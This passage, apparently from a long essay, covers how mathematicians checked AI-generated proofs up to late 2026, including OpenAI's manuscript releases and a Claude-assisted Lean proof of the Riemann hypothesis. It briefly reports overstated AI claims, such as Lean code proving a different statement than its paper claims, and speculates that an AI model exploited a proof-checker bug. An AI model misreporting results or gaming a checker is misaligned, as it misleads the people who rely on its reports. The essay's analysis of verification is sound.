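The first reports of problems took about eight hours in 2026, whereas Immerman's letter appeared six days after Deolalikar sent out his manuscript. AI accounts for some of the difference, but Masullo's draft was also easier to fault. Masullo had left some of his gaps open and labelled them, while Deolalikar had filled his with assertions that only an expert could see were false. Better evidence for what AI adds is that ninety people could formalize a 940-page manuscript in ten days or less. Nobody tried to formalize Deolalikar's proof in 2010. By Hales's estimate of a week for each textbook page, that would have taken one person about two years at the time.

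In 2010 hundreds of people commented, but a handful of specialists in logic and complexity raised the objections that settled the matter. Most of the others asked questions, explained the background to one another or maintained the wiki, so that by the end of the week a mathematician who knew no finite model theory could follow Immerman's objection. In 2026 people with less specialised knowledge could contribute more directly, by running AI agents and checking the agents' reports. Recognising that one missing step contained the whole difficulty still took some knowledge of the subject, even with an AI model's help.

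Neither author had planned to be judged in public so soon. Deolalikar had asked a few colleagues for comments, and his draft spread without his announcing it. Much of the discussion on Lipton's blog was courteous, and people spent days looking for something to salvage from his ideas. Aaronson's offer was less gracious, since he was an expert publicly signaling that the proof was almost certainly wrong before he could say where. But the offer honestly reflected his confidence, and the proof did turn out to be wrong.

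Masullo's supporters announced his claimed proof, and some of the criticism was about them. Calegari thought that Vakil should not have posted the manuscript himself, because Vakil's position implied an endorsement by the American Mathematical Society and because the post set up a "battle" in the press between humans and machines. Calegari also wrote that there had been rumours around 2017 that Masullo had proved GRH and several other major conjectures, and that every report had made Calegari doubtful. He added that he had never met Masullo and that readers should treat these remarks with great caution.

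Mathematicians use an author's history in this way because nobody has time to read every claimed proof of a famous conjecture. This is a reasonable way to decide what to read first. Using that history in public is much harder to justify, because a rumour reaches many people who can't assess it and the author has no good way to answer it. Once readers had found the gap, the rumours added nothing to the case against the proof.

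### Which proofs get this kind of reading

Each manuscript was about a problem with a $1 million prize, which largely explains why so many people set aside other work to examine it. Most theorems get far less attention. Nobody organised a wiki for Thurston's bounded image theorem, for example, even though specialists knew it lacked a proof.

Even a famous problem holds people's attention only for a while. Deolalikar's second version, which was supposed to answer the objections, went privately to a few researchers and never got the week of attention that the first version did. Even if it had been public and somewhat better, it might have struggled to find readers, since most people had already made up their minds.

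Crowds are also much better at showing that a proof fails than at showing that it works. A single bad step is enough to reject an argument, and anyone who finds one can point it out for others to check. People can therefore divide the work without anyone having to understand the whole manuscript. But a hundred reports of "I found nothing wrong in my part" can't be combined to show that the proof is correct. If Immerman had not responded and nobody had thought of XORSAT, the lack of these objections would not have been strong evidence for Deolalikar's proof, though some people would surely have taken it that way. Formalization can fill this gap. Writing every step in Lean establishes the proof, and getting stuck at least shows where to look for a problem.

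A proof may be so vague that critics can't say which step is wrong, only that they don't see how it is supposed to work. The author can then answer each objection with another clarification. Lian and Liu had this difficulty with Givental's proof. Deolalikar's critics partly avoided it by testing his method on an easy problem, but such a problem isn't always available.

McBurnett rightly calls the project on Masullo's manuscript "refereeing at a speed and depth no journal could match", though a journal editor would probably have returned the manuscript the same afternoon after seeing the words "Include section" in a crucial place. Agents may make this kind of reading practical even for papers that nobody is excited about. In 2010 it took a week of attention from experts like Immerman or Tao, who would give that much time only to a famous problem. Agents can read an obscure paper as readily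 as a famous one, but ninety people volunteered this time because the problem was the Riemann hypothesis.

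## How mathematicians received AI-generated results, 2023 to October 2026

Ninety people and their agents examined Masullo's manuscript. On 6 October 2026, six weeks before it appeared, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts by an AI model at once, far too many for volunteers to examine in the same way. Until then, mathematicians had received AI-generated results one or a few at a time, and how people checked them depended on the kind of result.

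### From FunSearch to the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023. It combined a language model that wrote short programs with an evaluator that scored their output. Its best-known result was a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, up from the previous record of 496. Nobody had to trust the model, because a computer can test every triple of points. AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the problems into Lean, Lean checked the proofs, and Gowers and the mathematician Joseph Myers marked them by the competition's rules.

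The first big embarrassment came in October 2025, when OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten open problems from Paul Erdős's list. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced the result in a post that he later deleted, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts how Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard archive of these problems, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions that were already published. The claim was wrong even if the proofs were sound, and a proof checker could not have caught the error because it doesn't test whether a result is new.

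Bloom was also among the people who checked OpenAI's next major claim. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture that the maximum grows only barely faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved it by finding arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows like n raised to a fixed power greater than 1.

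According to Kallel and El Louadi's *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), Bloom, Gowers, Noga Alon, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the argument on the day of the announcement. (Mentat reports nine mathematicians rather than five.) Kallel and El Louadi add that the group traced the argument's crucial ideas to earlier work by people, and that Gowers indicated he would recommend the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals. Apart from its speed, this was the ordinary route to acceptance. OpenAI had presumably shown the argument to experts before announcing it, and they understood it well enough to shorten it and sign the shorter version.

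### Lean proofs that came with the papers

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results, most of them on problems that had been open for decades. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each. The Lean proofs had no missing steps and used only the three standard axioms, and OpenAI had prepared them so that a second kernel could check them. Kallel and El Louadi call this close to exemplary, but people were still arguing about one of the ten results four weeks after publication.

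One result from OpenAI was a counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes, which says roughly that one can recover certain infinite groups from an algebra of operators built from them. The conjecture covers only groups in which every element g other than the identity has infinitely many conjugates (elements of the form hgh⁻¹). Within a day, someone posted a critique claiming that OpenAI's groups lacked this property. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and commentators found an apparent error in it. They also noticed that its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website and that the text read as if an AI had written it. Some participants asked language models which side was right.

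Kallel and El Louadi explain the trouble by separating three questions: whether the proof follows the rules, whether the formal statement means what mathematicians meant, and whether the result is new and important. A kernel can check the first, but they argue that no program can settle the second. To check that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q, a program would need a formal version of Q to compare with S. Somebody would then have to judge whether that version expresses Q, which is the original problem again. The argument adapts Fetzer's point about programs and physical machines.

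Their best example of how S and Q can differ comes from the project to formalize Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, the most careful formalization of its time. The conjecture says that no packing of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74 percent. In 2017 Scharf noticed that Hales had bounded the density inside a ball of radius r by

π/√18 + c/r,

where c could depend on the packing, although the intended statement needed one c for all packings. For any single packing, the extra term shrinks to nothing as r grows, so the long-run density is the same either way. But only the intended version guarantees that one radius is large enough for every packing at once. Seidel had found the same kind of gap in Cauchy's proof in 1847.

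Kallel and El Louadi also measured how much of OpenAI's August release a person would have to read. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements only 56 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement of the Connes result was 223 lines long, which a reader with the right expertise could read in an afternoon. But the statement files contained 218 definitions of their own, and a reader would have to compare each with the usual meaning of the term. OpenAI's records listed the whole collection as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that this label doesn't prove that nobody read the statements.

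They take no side on the mathematics, but their account largely answers the critique. They accept that the formal statement requires infinitely many conjugates and defines this in the standard way. Lean accepted a proof that OpenAI's groups satisfy this definition, so the groups do satisfy it. The remaining questions for an expert concerned other definitions. For instance, the file defines a condition called property (T) using only representations of the group up to a certain size. This looks harmless, because any larger representation that violated the condition would contain a smaller one that also did, but only someone who knows the subject is likely to see that.

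Five weeks later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. This settled a problem with a $1 million prize. Lean was again involved from the start. OpenAI published a Lean proof together with its 166-page paper, so Lean's kernel had checked the argument before most mathematicians had heard of it.

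Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, was most impressed that the Lean proof took 17 hours. He started from the old estimate of 40 hours to formalize a textbook page and assumed a research paper is 20 times harder, which gives 132,800 hours of human work for 166 pages. The factor of 20 is a guess, and an hour of OpenAI's computing isn't comparable to an hour of one person's time, but even a much smaller saving would change which proofs people choose to formalize.

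### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October release, doesn't state how many problems the model had solved. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted its results into 372 groups and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Other outlets rounded the number. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports more than 350 findings, and Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports nearly 400.

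OpenAI itself claimed full solutions for only 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions of special cases for another 27 percent. By that count, the model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried, which included some that specialists considered out of reach.

The most famous of the new theorems concerns the zeta function. The zeros in the Riemann hypothesis were already known to have real parts between 0 and 1. OpenAI's 199-page paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the result rules out a quarter of the strip. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a thin region whose width shrinks to zero. Leech and colleagues thought the Lean statement was unlikely to misrepresent the theorem, since it is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function.

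Another paper answered Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. This proof was harder to accept at first because it depended on two other papers in the release, which nobody had yet confirmed. When mathematicians publish gradually, they usually know how much the community trusts a result before they build on it, but this whole chain of results came out on the same day.

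Reports also differ on how many papers had Lean proofs. Signal Desk gives 300 out of 719, or 42 percent; the total is presumably 719 rather than 722 because OpenAI had by then withdrawn three papers. Buzzard wrote on Xena that around 45 percent of the 722 papers had some Lean code, but he also referred to 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40 percent. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, refer to only 162 machine-verified papers. That is less than a quarter of the 722 papers but 44 percent of the 372 problems, so they may have counted problems instead of papers.

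More importantly, Buzzard found that in around 38 of the 290 cases, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and he suspects that the company released whatever it had finished. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 instead. A reader who heard that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" would naturally assume that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

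McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and ran his own checks on them, though he said he didn't understand any of the proofs. The checks were useful, but they couldn't have revealed the problem with paper 194, because its Lean code is a valid proof of something other than what the paper claims. Finding that problem required someone to compare the code with the paper.

OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. It repaired 14 others within four days of the release. A referee can easily miss a wrong sign, but the error would normally stop a formal proof at once, so the withdrawals are a good argument for formalizing the remaining papers.

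### First reactions

The blog Proofs and Prompts collected short responses from mathematicians in the first few days. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought of the theorem about the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu looked through the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in his field. Some people still insisted that the solved problems in their own fields weren't so important, but Wu felt he was past that stage.

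Henry Wilton cared about at least a dozen of the problems. He expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months, and said the write-ups seemed to "vary wildly in quality". He regarded open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over generations to give their work structure and goals, and he thought OpenAI was using them up for its own financial benefit. He also complained, correctly, that OpenAI hadn't named any authors or submitted the papers to journals. He said it hadn't explained how often its model failed either, but OpenAI had published the number of problems attempted, which gives a rough failure rate.

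Jake Boggan had worked on and off for 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a problem about networks, when he found it listed as number 180. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he said he had enjoyed the thousands of hours he spent on the problem, and that hearing it was solved made him "sad in a far-off way".

### An attention budget

If two referees each spent 40 hours on every manuscript, reading all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts would take 57,760 hours, or about 32 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year. The 40-hour figure is arbitrary and sometimes too low, since it would allow each referee 12 minutes a page for the 199-page paper on the zeta function. OpenAI said that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or roughly 1,100 hours for 372 problems.

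The thirty-two years of refereeing would fall on the few specialists in each subject, some of whom had just seen nearly every major problem in their field appear on the same list. More than 7,000 people had signed a declaration on AI and mathematics by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Dividing the papers equally among them would have meant about eight hours of refereeing each, but most of them could not have refereed most of the papers.

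Lean proofs save some of this time. About 252 manuscripts have Lean code that states the main theorem. If two people each spent eight hours comparing the formal statement with the paper, the checking would take 4,032 hours. The other 470 manuscripts would still need 37,600 hours of ordinary refereeing, so the total would fall only from 32 years to 23. If every manuscript had a suitable Lean proof, the total would fall to just over six years, but the checkers would only have confirmed what the proofs prove, without learning the proofs themselves.

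Kallel and El Louadi made a similar argument in August, before the release. If the experts in a field have *H* hours to spare and each formal statement takes *a* hours to check, they can check *H*/*a* statements, however fast machines produce new ones. They believe *a* will not fall much, because the work needs people who know both the subject and Lean. This seems too pessimistic, partly because they themselves advise authors to use library definitions wherever possible. Once specialists have agreed on a definition of property (T) in Mathlib, nobody has to check it again for the next theorem. Agreeing on such definitions would take years, though, which was too late for the manuscripts that had already arrived in October.

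### DeMillo and Lipton's reply to the release

DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 attack on program verification, thought that the October release proved them right. They called it "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argued that producing a proof now takes almost no effort while reading one takes as much as ever, and that OpenAI expected mathematicians to work as its unpaid content moderators. They organised their case under three headings: specification, regress and utility.

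DeMillo and Lipton argue that the formal specification of an open problem is a large and delicate piece of software. A model could misread one condition and then produce a flawless proof of something trivial. They recall how long it took to find a definition of "polyhedron" that made Euler's formula true. Kallel and El Louadi's 218 definitions support this concern, as does paper 194 to some extent. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that the definitions for interesting theorems will never stop changing, so formal provers will always report failure, but the theorem on the zeta function was already a counterexample.

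The regress argument is that any checker must itself be checked, so a reader of a Lean-verified paper must trust the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the kernel, and the software and hardware underneath. But the reader doesn't need to trust the model's reasoning, since the kernel checks the finished proof no matter how the model found it. The translation matters only where it affects the statement of the theorem.

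DeMillo and Lipton report that during the summer of 2026 Lean's kernel accepted several invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted them, although a second checker is supposed to catch such errors. This is their best evidence, and it justifies checking AI-generated proofs more strictly than human ones. However, it concerns bugs that people found and could fix. Buzzard, who also mentions such a bug, wrote in November that nobody had finished testing OpenAI's Lean proofs, but that he had no reason to expect them to fail further tests.

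DeMillo and Lipton also cite OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts as evidence that the automated process is fragile. But the manuscripts had no Lean code, so while they show that the model makes mistakes in informal proofs, as people do, they aren't evidence about mechanical checking.

A reader who accepts that the specification is right and the kernel is sound can still ask whether the proof is useful. DeMillo and Lipton say that a machine-verified proof carries one bit of information, verified or not verified, and that a manuscript's usefulness is "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. This is too strong even for a proof that nobody understands. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and some of these need only a weaker assumption, which the new theorem proves. Four other papers in the release had already cited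 the result. Most of the 722 manuscripts are also written in ordinary mathematical prose, so people will find out by reading them whether they can learn from them.

Roman Sauer learned something from the solutions straight away. He found that the solutions to problems 207 and 335, two very different problems, both used a trick of his own, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He called these solutions "deeply creative".

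DeMillo and Lipton's practical proposal is better than their argument about usefulness. They challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, submit an abstract for a short talk at an American Mathematical Society meeting, and send somebody who can explain the proof and answer questions from the audience. The society accepts almost any reasonable abstract for these talks. A company that did this would risk its reputation on the proof being correct, as any mathematician does. It would also need somebody who understood the proof, which is probably the hardest requirement.

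Kallel and El Louadi had already concluded that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right in their 1979 paper that unread proofs confer no belief, but wrong that mechanization was futile. They are clearly correct by now about mechanization. The claim about unread proofs needs qualifying, since mathematicians have good reason to believe a theorem with a nine-line statement and a checked proof, even if they haven't read the proof.

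### Declarations, rules and a lecture

The Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to keep credit and responsibility with people. Thousands have signed it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and about half of all new mathematics papers now disclose a contribution from AI. Johannes Schmitt, a co-author of the declaration, believes the real share is higher, because some people publish long technical papers outside their field that read like AI writing and don't mention AI.

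AI companies haven't followed the declaration consistently. OpenAI signs papers with the company's name, Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Gowers had doubts about the principle. He pointed out that the disproof of Erdős's conjecture used difficult mathematics developed by people, but he thought no human deserved credit for the solution itself.

According to David Holmes, another co-author, this is so awkward because an author traditionally has the idea, writes the text, answers questions about it and is embarrassed if somebody finds a mistake, while an AI model can do only some of these things. Hexagon, a new preprint server, separates these roles. Somebody must take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand. This is close to the kind of label Jaffe and Quinn wanted, though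 theirs concerned whether a proof existed rather than whether the contributor understood it.

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published their own declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted on his blog. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that companies were using problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians had used them to develop understanding and train students. A solution traditionally led to years of talks, discussion and simplification, and eventually to a textbook. They feared that mass-producing "true/false" statements would leave nobody to do this work.

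Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, published *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) six days later. It begins with an example of what people can learn from a problem they fail to solve. When he was about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He got nowhere, but discovered that you always reach n! if you take the differences between successive nth powers, then the differences between those, and so on. For the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64, the differences are 7, 19 and 37, then 12 and 18, and finally 6, which is 3!.

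OpenAI responded to some of these concerns. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, it announced that it was working with an independent group on how to review and communicate its results. It consulted the group before the October release and promised better citations and exposition, and funding for workshops on major AI-generated results. These are sensible measures, but workshops held after a release don't reduce the reading that specialists suddenly have to do.

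Tao proposed a bigger change in his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer. He wanted mathematicians to care less about generating proofs, especially about being first, and more about digesting them. He used "digestion" to mean exposition, refereeing, publication and what he called canonicalization, in which a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". He considered this last step the most valuable. His point about first proofs fits the history of Thurston's theorems on foliations. Tao also expected proofs to become abundant rather than scarce, a change for which journals and prizes were poorly prepared.

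It is less clear who will digest the proofs. Tao called AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because models tend to dwell on trivial steps and rush through the interesting ones. If models improve at this, the companies that produce the proofs could also help people understand them. Otherwise, his proposal would mean asking specialists to spend much more time on work that has rarely earned them credit.

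### Mathematicians who welcomed the change

Sauer was stunned by what the model had done with his trick, but he didn't want mathematicians to retreat to whatever skills seemed uniquely human. He thought this would keep shrinking their role, and that they should instead greatly broaden their idea of what a mathematician does. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would "not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that people's idea of understanding has changed before. No individual can fully absorb the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take a community of mathematicians. The comparison is fair for a single enormous proof but less reassuring for hundreds of new ones, because the classification took decades and the people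 who wrote it were there to explain it.

McBurnett also quotes Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, who looked forward to the end of an "ownership culture" in which mathematicians compete to be the first to prove theorems. They compared credit for theorems to gold in a city where strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Once anyone can make gold, it no longer works as money, and people have to value something else. They hoped that exposition, teaching and synthesis, which Thurston had called "non-credit-producing", would now bring recognition. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says he held these views before then.

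They told young mathematicians that "there is no race with AI to win". That is probably good advice for enjoying mathematics, but doctoral students still have to persuade hiring committees. Henry Bradford, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, feared that bright young people might no longer have a reason to spend years becoming good enough to contribute to research. He wanted mathematicians to agree on a realistic way for young scholars to establish a career.

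## The Riemann hypothesis proved in 17 million lines of Lean

Most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were ordinary papers that a specialist could read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no accompanying paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, although nobody could yet explain why the hypothesis was true.

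### The hypothesis and the release

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is that the zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2, apart from those at the negative even numbers. If true, it limits the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes, the logarithmic integral. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate gives 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the error is below 550 at a million and grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this the best possible control over the count of primes. OpenAI's October theorem, which excludes real parts above 7/8, gives a much weaker bound.

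People announce proofs of the hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong. Maier took this one more seriously because Alpöge is an established number theorist and because a computer could check the proof. Alpöge posted a four-page note with links to the code. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) counts 175,187 files leading up to five theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalized form for Dirichlet L-functions.

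The note gives only a rough outline of the argument, which descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis about the number of points on a curve over a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a function that is zero many times over at each of these points, as x³ is zero three times over at x = 0. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if each point counts m times, there are at most D/m points. This method is hard to apply to whole numbers because repeated zeros are also zeros of the derivative, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. According to Alpöge, Claude's substitute was a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates one repetition. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected to astonish his colleagues. He admitted having little mastery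 of the area of number theory that this part relies on.

He also had a machine-written prose version, but thought it would be inappropriate to post such "slop". He said it was more than 250,000 pages long. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he said three days later that this was a joke and that he had inflated the document on purpose. The actual length was about 60,000 pages.

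Anthropic had been more patient in August with an earlier result of Claude's about the zeta function. Claude wrote a paper on that result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and a colleague then examined the work while another employee produced a Lean version with Claude. In November, Alpöge wrote that he alone was responsible for not waiting longer.

### Buzzard's four questions

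Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published a post on Xena about what to ask when somebody says that Lean has checked a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers his four questions in turn:

1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one?
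4. Is the proof valid according to independent checkers?

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small trial of these questions on the website's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but in thirteen places the site's pages overstated what the files proved. People with a valid proof can easily exaggerate what it proves, which is a good reason to start with the statement.

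The first question was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had a definition. Under this definition, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Somebody had to think about each condition. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an artificial value there, and the definition excludes that point.

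Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe building the theory of these functions in Mathlib, including the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. They used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies, for instance, that infinitely many primes end in 7. That proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been badly wrong. A journal accepted their paper in June 2025, seventeen months before Alpöge's release, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to suit his proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had asked for this kind of independence in 1979.

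Buzzard's post gives an example without this advantage. The AI company Axiom had announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He wrote that by far the strongest evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove the theorem.

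Compiling 17 million lines takes a powerful computer. When Buzzard first tried to compile the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Within a day, dozens of other people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file.

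Sutherland, at MIT, and Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, both ran their checks using Claude Code, an agent built on the model that had helped to find the proof. Readers don't have to rely on Claude's report of the results, because the checkers are separate programs and the two mathematicians published logs or scripts that let others repeat the work.

The third question matters because code can look as if it proves one theorem while proving another. Rute (2025) discussed this a year earlier on the Lean community's chat, when people were working out what to require of a claimed proof. Besides sophisticated exploits, he mentioned the simple trick of placing inconsistent variables before the theorem, which makes it trivially true. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independently written programs confirmed that it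 exactly matched the theorem in Alpöge's library. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that his 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, which rules out a quiet change to the meaning of "zeta".

For the last question, the communities exported the proof as inert data, which no malicious code in the original files could affect, and gave it to several checkers written in different programming languages. All accepted it. Nanoda, the main outside checker, took 28 minutes in Sutherland's run. In Rubinstein's run it checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the five results depend on. Separate checkers were worth using because Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, had found that the same version of Lean had a bug outside the kernel that let a nonsensical proof appear with blue checkmarks.

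### Who checks the checkers

Four months earlier, as DeMillo and Lipton pointed out, Lean's kernel and nanoda had both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Ramana Kumar had produced it with AI and published it on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that in some self-referential definitions of data types, the kernel dropped, and so never checked, any parameter that the data didn't use. A meaningless expression in that position could therefore lead to a contradiction. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

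Nanoda did check the parameter, but the version in question was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Kumar's proof filled the unchecked position with something this version would accept. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson asked what independent checkers were for. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compared them to a spare car that people tow everywhere and that breaks down along with the first. De Moura's account, published two days later, largely answers this. By then, an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These came from a deliberate search for bugs, so Paulson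 might reply that he meant proofs people had relied on. Still, the Collatz proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and an update had already fixed one of those bugs.

Lean's developers then added checkers that have their own correctness proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he created the first, con-leche, during a summer of leave. He had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked, but AI had become very good at finding such bugs. He thought verified checkers were the only real fix.

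According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude worked under Breitner's close supervision to write con-leche and a proof that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, set theory contains a model in which they all hold. "False" holds in no model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The compiler and other software that con-leche runs on could still have faults, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same fault is unlikely to exist in both languages' software. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

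This is partly circular, because the official kernel, which had just failed, checked the proof about con-leche, and Claude had a large part in both con-leche and the Riemann proof. But a false proof could have got through only if the official kernel had accepted a false proof about con-leche, con-leche contained an error, and Alpöge's files exploited that error as well as others in nanoda and the remaining checkers. This is far less likely than an error in a long human proof that two referees have read.

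The regress also has to end in an assumption. Con-leche's proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) showed how strong the assumption is. They proved that Lean can establish a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when the statement follows from the usual axioms of set theory plus the axiom that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" infinite sizes. The Riemann hypothesis can be written as such a statement. People who trust the Lean proof therefore assume a little more than the usual axioms, though nothing that set theorists would find strange.

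### Who answers for the proof

On the day of the release, the Association for Human Mathematics argued in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. The group feared that AI companies wanted to excuse people from responsibility for scientific work and make researchers depend on machines the companies control.

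An ordinary author can explain why a step works and try another approach if it doesn't. Alpöge could vouch for the code, but he said he would have struggled to answer detailed questions about some of the central ideas. The volunteers who compiled the code took responsibility for their checks, but that doesn't make them responsible for the argument either.

The association's weakest point was that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that the proof was correct. Nobody has full certainty about any long proof, and by the next day the evidence for this one was better than a journal usually gets. The association's concern about dependence is more persuasive about understanding the proof than about checking that it is correct. Anyone with a big enough computer can run the checkers without Anthropic's permission, but most of the work of explaining the proof has so far used commercial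 AI models.

### What a reader gets from the proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede make an objection that would apply even if no AI company were involved. They argue that proofs have a special status because they give people reasons to believe a theorem without relying on testimony. Somebody who has read the argument about √2 no longer needs to take anybody's word for it, and can pass the argument on. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians constantly trust each other in practice, but a mathematician can in principle check an intelligible proof alone. They think a proof should be something people can understand and share, and Alpöge's code is neither intelligible nor shareable in this sense.

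*When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) gives a good answer to part of this. It responds to a joke by the astrophysicist Angela Collier, in which an imaginary AI user boasts of a proof that is 250,000 pages long, "so you cannot check it". In reply, sunshowers argues that you can check it if you trust Lean's theory and implementation, because the purpose of a formal system is to separate whether a theorem is valid from whether anyone understands its proof.

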